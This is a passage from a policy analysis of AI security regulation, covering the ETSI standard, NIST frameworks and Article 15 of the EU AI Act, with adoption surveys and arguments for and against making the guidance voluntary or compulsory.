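ETSI requires much less once a system is running. Operators have to log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended. The tax office would meet the requirement if it recorded every letter its model sorted but never looked at the log. Independent security testing is also optional, and so is treating a major update as a new model.

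Some of the required provisions are also easier for an assessor to check than others. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a hash, but judging whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", as another provision requires, is much harder because no known defence stops every evasion attack. An assessor would probably have to accept evidence that the developer had tested the system against some attacks and limited the damage from others.

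Prompt injection is a notable gap in the ETSI standard. Its introduction mentions the indirect form as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no provision names it or deals specifically with agents. The most relevant requirement is that a system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This is sensible and matches the agencies' advice on agents, but it doesn't cover approving or undoing individual actions.

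ETSI assigns duties by role. The tax office counts as a developer, a system operator and, because it controls the letters, a data custodian, so most of the 49 required provisions apply to it. If it chooses a poorly documented LLM, it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. An acceptable justification might be that every comparable model is just as badly documented, so the standard doesn't stop organisations from using such models.

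The taxpayer's position is unclear. ETSI defines end-users as employees and consumers who use an AI system, which doesn't seem to cover someone who posts a letter. It defines a separate category, "affected entities", as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on their output. A taxpayer whose appeal goes to the wrong queue is directly affected, so on a literal reading the taxpayer fits neither category. The "not" may be a drafting mistake, since DSIT introduced the category after respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out consumers affected by other people's use of AI. The same wording appears in the UK Code.

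DSIT said in July 2026 that it would soon update the Code to match the standard. The main texts are already nearly identical, so an organisation that follows one already follows most of the other.

### The American route

NIST, which also built the Dioptra test bed, has adapted several of its general security documents to AI. The adapted versions differ in how specific they are and in who has to follow them.

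NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a list of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. In July 2024 NIST added a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI and other very capable models. Its practices include checking training data for signs of poisoning and tracking where the data came from, when that is known. The profile is voluntary, though a buyer can require it in a contract.

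The control overlays are more specific. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for information systems, such as controls on access and logging, and US law and government policy require federal agencies to use it. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The tax office's letter-sorter would come under predictive AI, and its drafting tool under generative AI.

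In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cyber profile for AI, based on its Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations use to plan and manage their security. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is meant to help managers set priorities, so it gives an assessor less to test than an overlay does.

NIST does not impose fines, but its controls become compulsory when Congress, the White House or a customer requires them. Even then, people may not comply. Auditors found that most AI uses at the US Department of Agriculture were running without the required authorisation.

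### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data and components, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

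Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the supporting standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone in December 2026. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect them adequately against cyber attacks.

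If the tax office were in an EU country, its letter-sorter would probably not be high-risk, because it only routes letters to queues and clerks make the decisions. If the office used a model to decide which poor families qualified for a benefit, Article 15 could well apply. Leaving the same model open to the same attack could therefore be a legal matter when it decides benefits, but only a failure to follow good advice when it sorts letters.

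If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has formally recognised for showing compliance with EU law, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for it in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. A company could therefore meet every requirement in EN 304 223 and still have to show separately that it complies with Article 15 of the Act.

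### How many organisations have adopted the advice

The NCSC supports its call for more training with a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of the 139 people they questioned, mostly ML engineers, researchers and data scientists, only 29 per cent said they knew about attacks on ML. The team recruited partly through online communities for ML practitioners, including one for a security toolkit, so awareness in the wider profession may have been lower.

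The survey also provides rare evidence of actual attacks. Twenty-four participants said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but only five described anything that Grosse and colleagues could identify as an attack on ML. In one case, workers labelling data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. Other participants reported ordinary problems, such as intruders using their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

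UK surveys since then have covered businesses in general. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) polled 350 businesses in January and February 2024, of which 239 already used AI. Of these 239, 40 per cent had security practices specifically for AI, 47 per cent had none and 13 per cent were unsure. The sample deliberately included many medium and large firms, and only 3 per cent of the businesses called took part, so it does not represent UK business as a whole.

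DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), with fieldwork from August to December 2025, gives a more representative figure. It found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had practices for managing AI security risks, which is about 7 per cent of all businesses. The later survey included firms that had not yet started using AI and had a different mix of firm sizes, so the fall from 40 to 24 per cent doesn't mean that practice got worse.

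Awareness is much higher among companies that sell AI security services. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 92 per cent had heard of the UK Code and 86 per cent of the ETSI standard, though fewer than half knew either in detail. Half referred to the documents when creating or selling services. This is encouraging, because businesses often get their security advice from consultants, while only 1 per cent name the NCSC as a source without prompting. But companies that sell AI security have good reason to know the Code, so the survey is weak evidence of what their customers know.

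None of these surveys measured how many developers and operators follow the Code. A business could have "practices for AI risks" just by telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot, which is a small part of what DSIT recommends. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a workshop on the Code, says that during the consultation many organisations already using AI reported minimal awareness of its particular security risks.

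GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Congress's audit office, suggests reasons for slow adoption. It covers organisations that use AI to defend their networks, but several of the obstacles probably apply more widely: cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, difficulty integrating new tools, and fragmented regulation. One of GAO's options for policymakers is to harmonise security requirements, which would help a company that has to document one dataset for a British customer, an American agency and an EU regulator. Another option is to apply basic security practices better. In a case from February 2026, an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that lacked multi-factor authentication.

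### Whether following the guidance reduces incidents

No survey cited here links following the guidance to fewer incidents, and simply comparing organisations that follow it with those that don't could mislead. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations that had already experienced an attack, or expected one, had more safeguards. If victims are more likely to adopt the guidance, organisations that follow it may record more incidents than others even if it works. They also keep better logs, so they notice attacks that others miss.

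Serious incidents are also uncommon, so a useful study would have to be large. If 5 per cent of organisations had a serious attack on an ML system each year, and following the guidance halved this to 2.5 per cent, researchers would need about 900 organisations that follow the guidance and 900 that don't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year. They would also have to show that the two groups faced similar threats. A government could make this easier by introducing requirements in stages, choosing at random which departments go first, and recording incidents the same way everywhere.

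For now, the case for the guidance depends on evidence about individual measures and on reasoning about how attacks work. That is enough for some of the advice, such as using safe file formats, which stop malicious code from running when a model loads. It is much less clear how many incidents a training course or a threat model prevents.

### The case for keeping the advice voluntary

Supporters of voluntary advice point first to the pace of change. Participants in the workshop on the UK Code warned that risk assessments from a year earlier might already be out of date. Getting from DSIT's consultation to the European standard took nearly 19 months, and the standard has no provision on prompt injection. A law would probably take longer to write and to correct. If it required a particular filter, companies might have to keep paying for that filter after attackers had learned to bypass it.

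This is a good argument against writing immature defences into law, but much of the guidance is more stable. Inventories, hashes and incident plans were useful before LLMs and will probably remain so. Legislators can also set the aim in law and leave the method to standards, as the EU has done. But until the standards arrive, a company may not know what an "appropriate" level of security is, which is partly why the EU has delayed its rules.

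Cost is a second concern. Suppose complying with a new duty costs every company £20,000. That is £4,000 per employee for a firm of five and £4 for a firm of 5,000. The small firm might stop using AI, or buy everything from a large supplier that can afford the paperwork. But a small firm that handles medical records can do a lot of damage, so exempting firms by size alone would be a mistake. A duty based on possible harm would spare a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements. ETSI already lets operators take the cost of implementation into account when choosing safeguards.

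Voluntary advice also makes international agreement easier. The agencies that endorsed the 2023 guidelines would have found it much harder to agree on fines. But agreement on general advice can hide disagreement about what that advice requires in practice, and it doesn't stop rules from diverging once some countries pass laws. A developer that sells high-risk systems in the EU will have to follow EU law whatever its own government recommends.

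### The case for legal duties

The main argument for duties is economic:

1. The owner of an AI system pays for its security, but other people bear much of the loss when it fails.
2. An owner who considers only its own losses will therefore buy too little security.
3. Customers can't correct this if they cannot judge a system's security or choose another supplier.
4. Voluntary advice does not change who pays or who bears the loss.
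5. A legal duty can make owners take measures that are worthwhile for everyone but not for them.

Suppose a measure costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by Δp. A breach costs the owner A and everyone else B. The owner gains from the measure if Δp × A > c, while society as a whole gains if Δp × (A + B) > c. If c is £50,000, Δp is 3 percentage points, A is £500,000 and B is £3 million, the measure would save the owner an average of £15,000 a year, so the owner would refuse to pay for it. But it would save society as a whole an average of £105,000 a year, more than twice its cost.

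The premise about losses has some support. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, the median business estimated that its most disruptive breach cost £0, and the figure for the worst 5 per cent of cases began at £4,000. These estimates cover the business's own costs from all kinds of breach, mostly fraudulent emails, and exclude losses to its customers. Costs this low might give a manager little reason to spend more on security. The law already shifts some losses back to the owner, since a data-protection regulator can fine a business that leaks personal details.

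Customers also appear to put little pressure on AI companies to build in security. In the 2024 survey, 39 per cent of businesses said they did not expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33 per cent were unsure. Security companies told DSIT that clients often underestimate the likelihood or impact of a breach. When asked what would encourage them to offer more services, 70 per cent of the AI security providers chose greater client demand and 51 per cent chose legislation. The providers would profit from both, so their answers are better evidence about the market than about what the law should be.

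Advice can still change behaviour without altering who bears the loss, because some owners don't know about the risk. The prospect of a later law also gives companies a reason to act early. In RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), an analyst at the defence think tank describes a common British pattern in which a consultation is followed by a code, then a voluntary pledge, then regulation. If few companies sign the pledge, ministers can argue that the voluntary approach has failed. The consumer-device code followed a similar path into law.

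The argument that duties would make owners take worthwhile measures is the weakest, because whether a measure is worthwhile depends on Δp, the amount by which it lowers the risk. If the measure in the example lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point, it costs £50,000 and saves £35,000 across everyone affected, so a law requiring it would do more harm than good. Nobody has measured Δp for most of the guidance. A duty also achieves little if organisations can satisfy it with paperwork alone or if nobody enforces it.

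The economic argument is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to check and known to work, such as publishing hashes, refusing model files that can run code, and limiting what a system may do. Governments have good reason to make these compulsory wherever a failure would mainly hurt other people. Experimental defences are better left to advice until there is more evidence that they work.

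Public bodies are a sensible place to start with mandatory requirements. A tax office doesn't lose customers if it neglects security, and ministers can often impose requirements on departments without a new law. Small firms would face no direct burden unless they supply the government.
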